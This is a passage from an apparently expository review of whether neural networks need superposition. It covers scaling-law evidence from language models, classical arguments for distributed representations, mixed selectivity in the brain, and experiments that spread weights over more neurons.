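The results also limit the 1/m law, which holds only above the critical width. For the earlier example of a million features with 20 active at once, k ln(d/k) is about 200, far below a width of 4,096. With 300 active it is about 2,400, and the layer could be above or below the critical width, depending on the unknown constant in front of the formula. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka that suggests such a threshold exists in practice. When Sarkar and Deka trained narrow networks to imitate a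 language model, the loss stopped falling at a floor if the width was below a critical value, which followed the same formula.

Uneven feature frequencies raise the critical width, because the rarest features are the last to get a direction. They also lower the loss, because training gives common features more room, which reduces the interference they suffer. But the theory covers only moderate unevenness. Several of the examples use α = 0.2, while word frequencies have an α near 1.

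### What language models show

To find out which regime real models are in, Liu and colleagues examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the output layer as the feature's direction. The output layer is the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for every next token. No row was close to zero, as the rows for dropped tokens would be, and the squared overlaps between rows were close to the 1/m of the toy model. By this measure, the models are in the strong regime.

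The models' losses fitted a constant plus a term inversely proportional to the width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. Liu and colleagues obtained a similar exponent for Chinchilla, the family of models from which DeepMind derived its 2022 scaling law. That law relates loss to the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.35. The number of parameters in the Chinchilla models grows roughly as the width to the power 2.5, so the exponent for width is 0.88 ± 0.06.

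These numbers distinguish between the two regimes if tokens are the right features. Token frequencies have an α near 1, so the strong regime predicts an exponent of 1, while the weak regime predicts one near 0, which would mean that wider models hardly improve. The weak regime would produce 0.91 only if α were about 1.9, which is much too steep for tokens. The strong regime doesn't fit perfectly, since 0.91 is more than two standard errors below 1, but its prediction is far closer than the weak regime's.

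The toy model minimizes squared error, whereas language models minimize cross-entropy, which measures how little probability they gave to the token that came next. This difference probably matters little, because near its minimum cross-entropy also rises with the square of small errors in the scores. Squared interference that falls as 1/m should therefore add a term to the loss that also falls as 1/m.

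A more serious difficulty is that the argument uses token frequencies as a proxy for the frequencies of all features. A model presumably also represents topics, grammatical roles and facts about people, and nobody knows how often those occur. If their frequencies had an α of about 1.9, a model could drop the rarer ones and its loss could still fall with the observed exponent. A defender can reply that tokens are the only features anyone can count, and that the loss depends directly on them.

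Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis measures only the output layer, not the middle layers. Strong superposition is also least surprising in the output layer. Vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so their rows could not all be orthogonal in a space of a few thousand dimensions. And because a model has to be able to predict any token, training favors giving each one a direction. A middle layer doesn't have to represent every feature and could drop many rare ones. The autoencoder results for Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that middle layers do hold more features than dimensions, but they don't show whether those layers keep nearly all features, as the strong regime requires.

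### Is interference what makes the loss fall?

Even if the models are in the strong regime, something else could explain the exponent. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so a fit to width alone attributes any effect of the additional layers to width.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, address this by giving each cause its own term. For a model with width m and ℓ layers, trained on D tokens, they propose

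loss = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀,

where L₀ is the loss that no model could avoid. They attribute the width term to superposition. For the depth term they assume that layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. The data term comes from the way gradients shrink as a model's predictions become more confident.

The formula fitted the losses of both the Pythia and the Chinchilla models well. This partly answers the objection about depth, because a width term of the expected form remains after accounting for depth. But Liu and Gore set the exponents to their theoretical values and fitted only the coefficients, so the fits show that 1/m is compatible with the data but don't rule out other forms. For Pythia, they estimated the two coefficients and L₀ from six models, and they describe the width and depth results for that family as less conclusive than those for training time.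 The Chinchilla data cover more shapes and support the formula better. Liu and Gore present their account as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

Separating width from depth does not show why width helps, and we cannot infer from the 1/m exponent alone that interference is the cause, because superposition is only one of the explanations that predict it. If each neuron contributes a noisy estimate and the network averages them, the variance of the average falls as one over the number of neurons, whether or not any features overlap. The same exponent follows if a task consists of many subtasks and the error on each is inversely proportional to the number of neurons devoted to it. Liu and Gore themselves use an averaging argument to explain the effect of depth, and it leads to 1/ℓ without superposition.

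An older and more widely held view traces the power laws in the loss to power laws in the data. If some facts and skills matter far more than others and models learn them in order of importance, the loss falls as a power law whose exponent depends on the data. The derivation for weak superposition is a simple version of this argument. Liu and Gore suggest that both views may be right at different times, with the data setting the exponents early in training and more general mechanisms setting them later.

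Unlike these alternatives, the superposition account predicts that if interference causes the loss, changing the overlaps between directions should change the loss even when width, depth and data stay the same. Liu and colleagues tested this in the toy model, using weight decay to control the overlaps, but not in a language model. The evidence from language models comes from comparing models that all appear to have strong superposition, without a weakly superposed model of similar size. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the match between exponents as a reason to run such tests and consider the mechanism not yet established.

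### From width to parameters and compute

If the account is right and interference causes the whole width term, a network in the strong regime has a better scaling exponent than one of the same width that drops features. That supports the claim that superposition is necessary at a fixed width, but developers pay for parameters and arithmetic rather than for width itself.

A standard transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. Doubling the width at the same depth halves the part of the loss that depends on width, but it quadruples the number of parameters. Liu and Gore calculate that parameters are best used by increasing width and depth together. The loss from both then falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of parameters, so halving it takes eight times the parameters. If the training data grow in proportion to the parameters, halving the total avoidable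 loss takes 64 times the compute. Strong superposition may well be better than dropping features, but reducing loss by adding width still takes large increases in parameters and compute.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much a network could gain from having no interference. When developers divide compute optimally between model and data, the data, width and depth terms are in the ratio 3:2:1, so the width term is a third of the avoidable loss. Removing it would reduce that loss by a factor of 1.5. Since the avoidable loss falls as the sixth root of compute, an architecture that did this without using more compute would perform as well as an ordinary model trained with about eleven times as much (1.5⁶ ≈ 11).

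Liu and colleagues describe superposition as potentially "a key contributor to loss". On their account, greater width helps because it reduces interference between features. The mathematics that favors sharing dimensions over dropping features therefore also gives a reason to remove interference. The 1/m law cannot hold all the way to m = d, where the width equals the number of features, because every feature can then have its own orthogonal direction and the interference vanishes.

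Whether removing superposition is practical depends on how a narrow network compares with a wider, sparser one that has the same number of parameters. In the toy model, the wider network would do much better. With 10,000 dimensions, it could copy 10,000 features without error using 10,000 nonzero weights, while a shared code for the same features in 1,000 dimensions uses a matrix with 10 million weights and makes errors. This comparison favors the wider network, because copying is the easiest possible task for a dedicated code and real layers have to combine features. But it shows that a code with a better exponent at equal width can still do worse at equal parameters. Evidence has to come from networks that do more than copy their input, such as those Shi and colleagues mention, which became more accurate when widened at a fixed number of nonzero weights.

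In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) held the number of parameters fixed while trading width against depth. They did not trade density against sparsity. They trained small language models in 152 shapes at twelve budgets, from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. For each model, they measured how strongly its output responds to small changes in the input and how much its responses to different inputs overlap. They combined the two measurements into a single number, F, as a measure of what they call gradient superposition.

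At budgets of 10 million parameters or more, shapes with a lower F had a lower loss, with correlations of at least 0.95 within each budget. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative. Sun and colleagues suggest that a poorly chosen shape amplifies errors, which raises both F and the loss. They proved this for a simple regression model where the network fits noise, but for language models they showed only a correlation.

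This does not establish that less superposition is better, because F does not count features and can be high merely because responses are strong. F also does not directly measure how features overlap inside a layer. A low F can be misleading, as a control experiment on a two-dimensional toy network shows. At the largest training set, a predictor that ignored its input and always returned the average answer had an F of exactly zero and a slightly lower loss than the trained network.

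In the tiny models Sun and colleagues trained, the best depth grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.46, which leaves width to grow with a power of only about 0.27. Liu and Gore's formula predicts one third for both. Additional depth was therefore a better use of parameters at that scale than the formula implies, though this may not hold for larger models.

### Proposals to encourage superposition

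Liu and colleagues suggest that if strong superposition makes better use of width, training methods that encourage it might allow smaller models to match larger ones. They see signs of this in nGPT, a transformer variant whose weight vectors and activations all have length one. These equal lengths keep features from fading away, as weight growth does in the toy model, and nGPT learns faster than a standard transformer. They also suggest that some optimizers that work well without weight decay may do so because they leave more superposition in place.

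Both readings are possible, but neither is well supported. Keeping every vector at length one also changes the size of the training steps relative to the weights, which could itself speed up learning. Weight decay also has other effects, and developers commonly use it because it tends to lower the loss. If it mainly suppressed useful superposition, we would expect it to raise the loss. To support the proposal, researchers would have to measure how many features the compared models represent and show that this number accounts for the difference in loss.

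The finding that motivates the proposal also weakens the case for it. If language models are already in the strong regime, they drop few features, and encouraging more superposition cannot move them from the weak exponent to the strong one. Liu and Gore think the exponents are fixed for the present kind of model and that improvements come from lowering coefficients such as c_m. A lower coefficient could still be valuable. For example, cutting c_m by a fifth would reduce the width term as much as making the model 25 percent wider. But such a gain is much smaller than the difference between 13 and 50 percent in the toy model.

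### Faster learning in a narrow network

The arguments so far concern the loss at the end of training. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether superposition also changes how quickly a network reaches that loss. They used a teacher-student model, in which a network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed function (the teacher). The input had 1,024 sparse features whose frequencies followed a power law, and the teacher multiplied each feature by a fixed number.

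A student with 1,024 dimensions did not need superposition. It learned common features first, because the error on each feature shrinks at a rate proportional to that feature's frequency. By time t it had learned roughly the t^(1/α) most common features, and its loss came from the rest. When the teacher treats all features alike, the total frequency of the remaining features falls as t^(−(α − 1)/α). At α = 1.1 the exponent is about −0.09, so doubling the training time reduces the loss by only 6 percent.

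Narrower students, with 128 to 512 dimensions, received the features through a fixed random projection. Their loss fell approximately as 1/t in the middle of training, whatever the value of α. The projection spread common and rare features over the same dimensions, so the students learned them all at similar rates instead of one after another. At one point in the middle of training, a 512-dimensional student had a lower loss than the full-width student, which had learned only about 400 of its 1,024 features by then.

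Chen and colleagues describe this as an acceleration of up to ten times. The figure is a ratio of exponents, 1 to 0.09, and does not mean that training finished ten times sooner. The advantage is also temporary, because the narrow students have too few dimensions and eventually level off at a loss above zero, while the full-width student's loss keeps falling toward zero.

The comparison changes more than the amount of superposition, because the narrow students had a ReLU and a bias and the full-width student had neither. Chen and colleagues can explain with linear mathematics why mixing evens out the learning rates, but the exponent of 1 appears only with the ReLU and the bias, and they do not know why it takes that value. They also trained with plain gradient descent, which takes very small steps for rare features. The optimizers used for language models adjust the step size separately for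 each weight, which might speed up the full-width student without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has established a comparable acceleration in language models.

Chen and colleagues also compared students of different widths at equal compute, which they estimated as training steps times m². The best width grew with the compute budget, roughly doubling for every tenfold increase. The number of features stayed at 1,024, so in this model the best student had less superposition at larger budgets.

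## The argument from generalization: distributed codes against one unit per concept

The arguments from capacity and scaling concern how accurately a layer can represent the features it is given. An older argument concerns how well a network generalizes to new cases. According to this argument, a network that spreads each concept over many units can apply what it learns about one concept to similar ones, while a network with one unit per concept has to learn each separately.

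This argument dates from the 1980s, but people often discuss it together with the present debate about superposition. The lecture notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) introduce the toy models of Elhage and colleagues as a modern approach to a puzzle from that period: how neurons can encode information effectively when each one helps represent many concepts. If superposition were simply a new name for distributed representation, decades of arguments for distributed representation would also support superposition.

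### Chimpanzees, gorillas and onions

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) is the classic statement of the argument. It distinguishes local representations, in which each item has its own unit, from distributed ones, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items.

Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas like them too. In a network with one unit per animal, learning this fact changes only the chimpanzee unit's connections, so nothing changes for gorillas unless some extra mechanism links the two. If the network instead represents the animals with overlapping patterns of active units, learning the fact about chimpanzees automatically changes the output for gorillas too. Suppose each animal activates ten units and the two share six. Strengthening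 the connection from each of the chimpanzee's ten units to an "onions" unit by 0.1 raises the output for chimpanzees by 1 and for gorillas by 0.6.

The amount that carries over is proportional to the dot product of the two patterns, which also determines interference. Hinton and colleagues write that when a network only has to remember unrelated items, the effects of generalization "are harmful and are called interference". Orthogonal patterns would remove both the interference and the generalization.

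The patterns that overlap here represent items, and two items' patterns can overlap simply because the items share a feature. Superposition is an overlap between the directions of the features themselves, so this argument does not directly support it.

If gibbons and orangutans turn out not to like onions, the taste begins to look specific to chimpanzees. Hinton and colleagues explain that a network will learn this distinction only if part of the pattern is the same for all apes and another part distinguishes the species. The smallest such network has five units, one for "ape" and one for each of the four species, so each animal activates two. Suppose all connections to the onions unit start at zero, and each lesson splits the correction equally between the two active units.

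| Lesson | Connection from "ape" | Output for gorillas |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 |
| Chimpanzees like onions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gibbons do not | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Orangutans do not | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The estimate for gorillas rises and then falls most of the way back, as it should. The output for chimpanzees has fallen from 1 to 0.625, so the network would need to train on chimpanzees again. This happens without superposition, because the five features have five orthogonal directions.

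### A million combinations of twenty features

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, made the argument by counting. A method that sorts inputs into clusters needs a number of parameters proportional to N to distinguish N regions of the space of inputs. With about as many parameters, a distributed representation can distinguish up to 2ᵏ regions, where k is the number of features that can be active at once. Twenty clusters give twenty regions, while twenty yes-or-no features can give 2²⁰, which is more than a million. (The words "up to" matter. If each feature draws one straight line across a plane, twenty lines make at most 211 regions, and only inputs with at least twenty dimensions allow the full million.)

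Distributed codes help a network generalize by letting it reuse parameters across inputs that are not close to one another. Distinguishing a million regions would be of little use if the network had to learn separately what to do in each. Bengio and colleagues assume that the data come from several underlying factors, and that most of what a network learns about one factor holds for many settings of the others. A linear readout of twenty features has only 21 parameters, so it can learn from few examples, provided the task depends on the features in a simple way.

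This exponential is the number of combinations of features, while the exponential in the capacity argument is the number of features. Bengio and colleagues define a distributed representation as one whose features can vary independently, and they recommend disentangling the factors behind the data. Their count does not require a layer to have more features than units.

### Sixteen objects in four codes

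In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argues that the term "distributed representation" covers two different ideas. One is composition, which represents an item by combining features that can vary independently, and the other is superposition, which lets features share units. Olah illustrates the difference with an example of coloured shapes that Thorpe devised in 1989 to compare neural codes.

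Four colours (red, green, blue and yellow) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle and star) combine to make sixteen objects. A linear detector learns to respond to red objects from examples of every object except the red triangle. Whether it then recognizes the red triangle as red depends on the code.

**One unit per object** takes sixteen units. The red triangle's unit was never active during training, so the detector has learned no connection from it and does not respond. A linear probe trained on all sixteen objects could easily predict "red", but Olah points out that this code should not be understood as having a red feature.

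**One unit per part** takes eight units, four for the colours and four for the shapes. Each object activates two units and each unit takes part in four objects, so the code is distributed. It has no superposition, because the eight features have eight orthogonal directions. Every pattern is the sum of a colour and a shape, and therefore

red triangle = red circle + blue triangle − blue circle.

A linear detector's outputs obey the same equation. If the detector gives 1 for the red circle and 0 for the two blue objects, it must give 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 for the red triangle, even though it was not trained on that object.

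**An arbitrary dense code** needs only four units, which have sixteen possible on-off patterns, and assigns one pattern to each object at random. It has superposition, with sixteen recoverable features in four dimensions. If "off" counts as −1, a pattern has a dot product of 4 with itself and at most 2 with any other, so a threshold of 3 identifies each object. Detecting red is much harder, because only 88 of the 1,820 ways to choose four patterns for the red objects allow a linear threshold to separate them from the other twelve. Even in those cases, the patterns of the other objects don't help predict which pattern represents a red triangle.

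**A systematic dense code** uses the same sixteen patterns but assigns them by rule. Two units encode the colour. Both are on for red, both are off for green, only the first is on for blue, and only the second is on for yellow. The other two units encode the shape in the same way. A detector that responds when both colour units are on recognizes red in any shape. If each colour and each shape counts as a feature, this code holds eight features in four dimensions. Red and green lie in opposite directions, like the pairs in the toy models. Olah similarly describes one of Thorpe's codes as composable colours and shapes in superposition.

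| Code | Units | Features | Superposition | Can a linear detector recognize an unseen red object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per object | 16 | 16 objects | No | No |
| One unit per part | 8 | 8 parts | No | Yes |
| Arbitrary dense | 4 | 16 objects | Yes | No |
| Systematic dense | 4 | 8 parts | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns vary independently. The equation for the red triangle holds for any code that adds a colour pattern to a shape pattern, however much the patterns overlap. Such a code therefore generalizes to the unseen object because it composes the two patterns. The effect of superposition is to reduce the number of units.

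Olah goes further and argues that the two compete. A layer of m on-off units has 2ᵐ patterns. If d features can occur in any combination, they need 2ᵈ patterns, so d can be at most m. If only one feature can occur at a time, d can be as large as 2ᵐ. The systematic dense code lies between these extremes. Its four colours and four shapes would have 256 combinations if they could occur freely, but each object has exactly one colour and one shape, so there are only sixteen, the most that four units can represent. Feature sparsity also lets a layer represent more features than it has units, because it rules out most combinations or makes them rare.

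Composition also has drawbacks. With one unit per part, a linear detector cannot respond to a red circle and a blue triangle while ignoring a red triangle and a blue circle, because its outputs for the two pairs always have the same sum. With one unit per object, this is easy. The code with one unit per part also cannot show which colour goes with which shape when two objects are present. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem and conclude that networks often need some units that respond to combinations.

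### Sharing units among unrelated words

In one part of the 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues do defend superposition in the present sense. They consider a network that must produce a word's meaning from its spelling. For most words the link is arbitrary, since "cat" and "cot" look alike but have unrelated meanings. The obvious design gives each word its own unit in the middle layer.

In their alternative, each middle unit responds to a whole set of words, such as those that begin with the same letters, and supports every element of meaning that belongs to any of them. An element becomes active only if all the active middle units support it. If each set contains s words, each word belongs to u sets, and a given element occurs in a share p of all meanings, then the probability of activating that element wrongly is

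(1 − (1 − p)ˢ⁻¹)ᵘ.

Unrelated words can share units only if the elements of meaning are sparse. With s = 40 and u = 10, the layer holds four times as many words as it has units. The probability of error is then about 1 in 77,000 for an element that occurs in 1 percent of meanings, but 85 percent for one that occurs in 10 percent.

The chapter reaches a similar conclusion about coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a large zone of a space and the zones overlap. In q dimensions, m units with zones of radius r locate a point with an accuracy proportional to m·r^(q−1). Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate. The code also fails when many nearby points are present at once.

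These arguments are about storage and anticipate the capacity argument by 36 years. They do not show that shared units help with new words. Hinton and colleagues write that in a purely arbitrary mapping, generalization "only causes unwanted interference".

One of their simulations comes closer to showing a benefit for unrelated items. They trained a network with twenty middle units on twenty words with random meanings, then added noise to its connections, which cut its accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 percent. When they retrained it on most of the words, it also improved on the few they had left out. Every word depended on the same connections, so repairing them for some words helped with the others. But the network had learned the omitted words before the damage. It also had as many middle units as words, so it did not have to share units for lack of room.

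### What mixed neurons in the brain can do

Neuroscientists study the same choice between codes in their work on mixed selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to several aspects of a situation. The mixing is linear if the neuron's response is the sum of its responses to each aspect, and nonlinear if its response to one aspect depends on the others.

Recordings from the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and memory, suggest that nonlinear mixing is useful. Two monkeys had to remember two pictures shown in sequence for one of two kinds of memory test. The combinations of pictures, order and test type made 24 conditions. Researchers used the activity of 237 neurons to estimate how many ways a linear readout could divide these conditions into two classes. With extra neurons simulated from the recorded ones, the activity patterns came close to spanning 24 dimensions, the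 maximum, at which a linear readout can make any of the 2²⁴ (about 17 million) divisions. The activity patterns of simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the conditions spanned fewer than eight dimensions.

The activity had fewer dimensions on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, although a decoder could still read from it which pictures they had seen. The lost dimensions came from the nonlinear part of the mixing. This suggests that the monkeys needed the combinations to act correctly, though a correlation with errors cannot prove it.

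The benefit resembles that of having one unit per object. Each combination of aspects gets a direction that a readout can use independently of the rest, which takes more dimensions than representing the aspects separately. The brain had hundreds of neurons for 24 conditions, so although the neurons were polysemantic, the experiment does not show an advantage in packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions.

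Flexible readouts also have a drawback. In simulations, *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* compared mixed neurons with an equal number of neurons that each responded to one cue. The mixed neurons were more accurate at conveying the exclusive-or of two cues, which depends on their combination, but less accurate at conveying each individual cue. However, *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* found that at least some nonlinear mixing almost always makes a code more reliable and efficient.

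Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, calculated how much mixing harms the recovery of separate stimuli. In their simplest model, one neuron gives weight a to the first stimulus and 1 − a to the second, and another neuron does the reverse. Both have independent noise of variance σ². Solving the two equations for either stimulus gives an estimate with variance

σ²(a² + (1 − a)²)/(2a − 1)².

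Without mixing (a = 1), this is σ². At a = 0.8 it is 1.9 times as large, and at a = 0.6 it is 13 times as large. At a = 0.5 both neurons carry the same mixture, so nobody can separate the stimuli. In a more realistic model of visual neurons, mixing reduced accuracy by several orders of magnitude for some pairs of similar stimuli, and the loss of accuracy increased with the number of stimuli.

Mixing harms the estimates when the weights for different stimuli overlap, which is also how interference arises in superposition. If one neuron responds to the sum of two stimuli and another to their difference, both neurons mix, but their weights are orthogonal and the estimates are as good as without mixing. Orhan and Ma show that with independent noise, orthogonal mixing is the best choice in their two-neuron model. Orthogonal mixing was impossible in their realistic model because its weights were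 never negative, and two sets of non-negative weights are orthogonal only if no neuron mixes the stimuli. Random mixing also worked well in large populations when the weights could be negative, presumably because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal.

### Whether image classifiers need selective units

Before the toy models of superposition appeared, researchers had already tested whether artificial networks benefit from specialized units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit of an image classifier favored one class of image, using the index

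(μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is the unit's average activity for its favorite class and μ₂ its average for all the others. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all.

Morcos and colleagues then switched units off and measured the drop in performance. In a small network that read handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no relation to its importance (a correlation of 0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, more selective units tended to be less important (−0.43). They also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The five that generalized best tolerated the loss of units better than the five that generalized worst.

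Other researchers questioned what these removals show. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some units matter little for overall accuracy but a great deal for particular classes. A network may also hold the same information in several units, so removing one does little harm. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that when Amjad and colleagues removed many units together, the results suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

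Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided the problem by changing selectivity during training, using a loss term that rewarded or penalized the average index. Penalizing selectivity raised one network's test accuracy by over 2 percent on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. In a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop of about 2 percent. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked whether the penalized networks had only rotated the selectivity into other directions, and found that it had mostly disappeared.

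These results are evidence against codes with one unit per class, but a class is not the same as a feature. In the code with one unit per part, the red unit responds to four of the sixteen objects. If each object is a class, the unit's index is (1 − 0.2)/(1 + 0.2), or 0.67, even though it is perfectly monosemantic. A unit that responds only to fur would likewise have a low index if many classes of animal have fur. Pushing the index toward 1 would discourage both kinds of unit, and so discourage the composition that helps a network generalize. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not examine selectivity for features, so the experiments do not show whether the better networks combined monosemantic units or packed many features into each unit.

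### What the argument leaves for superposition

The classical argument is persuasive, but it applies to a code that gives every whole object or concept its own unit. People who think networks could do without superposition can instead propose that each feature has its own dimension and that objects are combinations of features. The networks with an "ape" unit and a "red" unit work this way, and they generalize in just the way that Hinton and colleagues wanted.

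Generalization indirectly supports superposition when width is fixed. A layer with four units and a dedicated code could keep only four of the eight colours and shapes. If it dropped red, no later detector could recognize red in any object, familiar or new. The systematic dense code keeps all eight, so it generalizes to more new objects. But this advantage comes from capacity, and it disappears once the layer has eight units.

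Overlapping features might also help more directly. If two features' directions have a dot product of 0.1, a tenth of what a linear readout learns about one carries over to the other. This is useful if the features are related, as "December" and "Christmas" are in the networks of Prieto and colleagues, and harmful if they are unrelated.

Even related features don't have to overlap if the network has enough dimensions, because it can give what they have in common a separate direction, as the "ape" unit does. What the network learns about chimpanzees then still carries over to other species. If that turns out to be wrong for the others, the network can weaken the shared connection and keep what it has learned about chimpanzees in the chimpanzee unit's own connection. Theorems and measurements on unseen combinations give more direct evidence about whether overlapping or orthogonal features work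 better.

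## The opposing case: superposition as a cost of narrow networks

Most of the benefits described so far arise because a network has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. Critics of the claim that capable networks need superposition therefore see it as a result of narrowness. In their view, a network's abilities come from the features it represents, and overlap between features lets a narrow network represent more of them but adds noise. If they are right, a wider network with the same features should work at least as well, provided the extra width doesn't require too much compute.

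### A noisy copy of a larger network

This view builds on the suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that a trained network is a noisy imitation of a larger, sparser one. In the larger network, every feature has its own neuron, and each neuron connects to only the few others it needs.

The layer described earlier, which stored two features in one dimension, is a small example of this. It behaves like a layer with two neurons and makes mistakes only when both features are present. The only benefit of the overlap here is that it saves a neuron.

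Critics can accept most of the evidence from the capacity and scaling arguments. A narrow network that uses superposition to imitate a wider one may well beat a narrow network that leaves most features out, and according to the 1/m law, the imitation improves as it gets more dimensions. Neither finding suggests that the imitation is better than the wider network.

In the toy models, the larger network exists by construction, because the list of feature values serves as its activations. For a language model, the larger network is a hypothesis, and nobody has one to compare with. Fully connecting a million neurons to a million others would take 10¹² weights, while connecting two layers of 4,096 neurons takes about 17 million. The critics' case therefore depends on the larger network being very sparse, with most of those connections unnecessary.

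Some overlap may also carry useful information rather than only adding noise. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of rock, paper and scissors, which a network might place 120 degrees apart in a plane because each beats one and loses to the other. If each had its own neuron, the directions would no longer encode this cycle, and later weights would have to encode it instead.

### The same weights spread over more neurons

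If overlap hurts performance, a network should improve when it gets more neurons but no more weights. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. In their main task, the network receives true-or-false values in groups of four, called clauses, and must decide whether at least one clause has all four values true. No two clauses share a value, so each clause counts as a separate feature. Half the examples are positive, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

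One experiment used eight clauses, and therefore 32 inputs. Kong and colleagues first trained a dense network with eight hidden neurons, each connected to all 32 inputs. They then replaced each neuron with two copies and divided its 32 input weights between them, with each weight kept in only one copy. This gave 16 neurons with 16 inputs each, so the number of input weights stayed at 256. Both copies also kept the original neuron's output weight, so the researchers removed the smallest weights to bring the total number of weights back down. They then trained the split and dense networks for the same additional time.

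The dense network reached 78.7 percent accuracy. A network with randomly divided weights reached 88.7 percent, and one with weights divided to keep each clause's four inputs together reached 99.4 percent.

To explain the improvement, Kong and colleagues count collisions, meaning cases where one neuron reads all the inputs of two different clauses and so receives conflicting training signals from them. In the dense network, every neuron has a collision for every pair of clauses. For this calculation only, let α be the number of copies made of each neuron and k the number of inputs per clause. If each copy keeps a random fraction 1/α of the inputs, it keeps all 2k inputs of two given clauses with a probability of about α^(−2k). There are α times as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions changes by a factor of about

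α × α^(−2k) = α^(−(2k − 1)).

For two copies and four inputs per clause, this is 1/128.

Random division can also break up clauses. In the eight-neuron network, the probability that no copy keeps all four inputs of a given clause is about 43 percent, which probably explains much of the gap between 88.7 and 99.4 percent. Kong and colleagues estimate that random division reliably preserves every clause only if the original network has more than about α^(k−1) ln(C/ε) neurons, where C is the number of clauses and ε is the acceptable risk of losing one. With eight clauses and a risk of 5 percent, the threshold is about 41 neurons.

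They also used the capacity formula of Scherlis and colleagues, which gives the fraction of a dimension that each feature takes up, to measure interference. In eight-neuron networks trained on eight clauses, the capacities added up to 3.9 dimensions before the split. After it, they totaled 7.0 with the informed division and 6.8 with the random one, or nearly a full dimension per clause.

The method also worked on images. For FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the networks took the pixels directly as input. For the other tasks in the table, a pretrained encoder called CLIP first turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and the researchers split only the classifier that took this list as input. The table shows test accuracy in percent for the narrowest and widest classifiers they tried on each task.

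| Task | Neurons per layer before the split | Dense | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, 10 classes | 3 | 63.5 | 79.8 |
| FashionMNIST, 10 classes | 10 | 85.2 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 4 | 32.7 | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 128 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet-100, 100 classes | 3 | 38.5 | 60.3 |
| ImageNet-100, 100 classes | 16 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| ImageNet-1k, 1,000 classes | 6 | 13.0 | 13.9 |
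| ImageNet-1k, 1,000 classes | 16 | 46.9 | 47.0 |

Kong and colleagues also tried to keep related inputs together, using the trained weights to guess which ones belonged to the same feature. This did no better than dividing the inputs at random, perhaps because the guesses were poor.

### Limits of the splitting experiments

These results count against the claim that superposition is the best use of a fixed number of parameters, but the large gains occur only in very narrow classifiers. At 128 neurons, the gain on CIFAR-100 is 0.1 percentage points. In the clause task, the gain for eight-neuron networks grew with the number of clauses up to about 16, then levelled off.

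The gain seems to depend more on the number of features per neuron than on width. With 25 neurons, a random split added 0.15 points when the classifier had to distinguish 40 CIFAR-100 classes and 0.93 when it had to distinguish all 100. Language models probably have many features per dimension, so splitting might help them too. But Kong and colleagues did not split any transformers, and present the method as a proof of concept.

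Fewer collisions may not be the whole explanation, because every extra neuron also adds a ReLU, which lets the network compute more complicated functions. A control experiment gave each copy a random selection of the original weights, which keeps the expected number of collisions the same as in a random split but can duplicate some inputs and miss others. With four neurons on CIFAR-100, the control did as well as the random split (51.0 percent against 50.9). With 32 neurons, it scored 76.0 percent, below both the random split (77.1) and the dense network (76.4). So keeping all of each neuron's inputs, as the split does, apparently also matters at larger widths.

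Defenders of superposition can also reply that the wider networks still share neurons among features. When Kong and colleagues gave the eight-neuron networks 32 clauses, the capacities added up to 16.9 dimensions after the informed split, or about half a dimension per clause. Less sharing worked better than more, but this doesn't show whether no sharing would work best.

Wider networks also have drawbacks. They store more activations, and ordinary hardware gains little speed from zeros scattered among the weights. Kong and colleagues partly address this by setting two of every four weights to zero, a regular pattern that some Nvidia chips can exploit. On CIFAR-100, this pattern reached 61.7 percent accuracy, almost the same as the 61.9 percent from a random split.

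Giving every feature its own neuron would leave far fewer weights for each neuron. Two layers of 4,096 neurons have about 17 million weights between them. Spread over a million neurons, those weights would give each neuron about 17 connections. Nobody knows whether that is enough to compute the features of a language model.

### Mixing with room to spare

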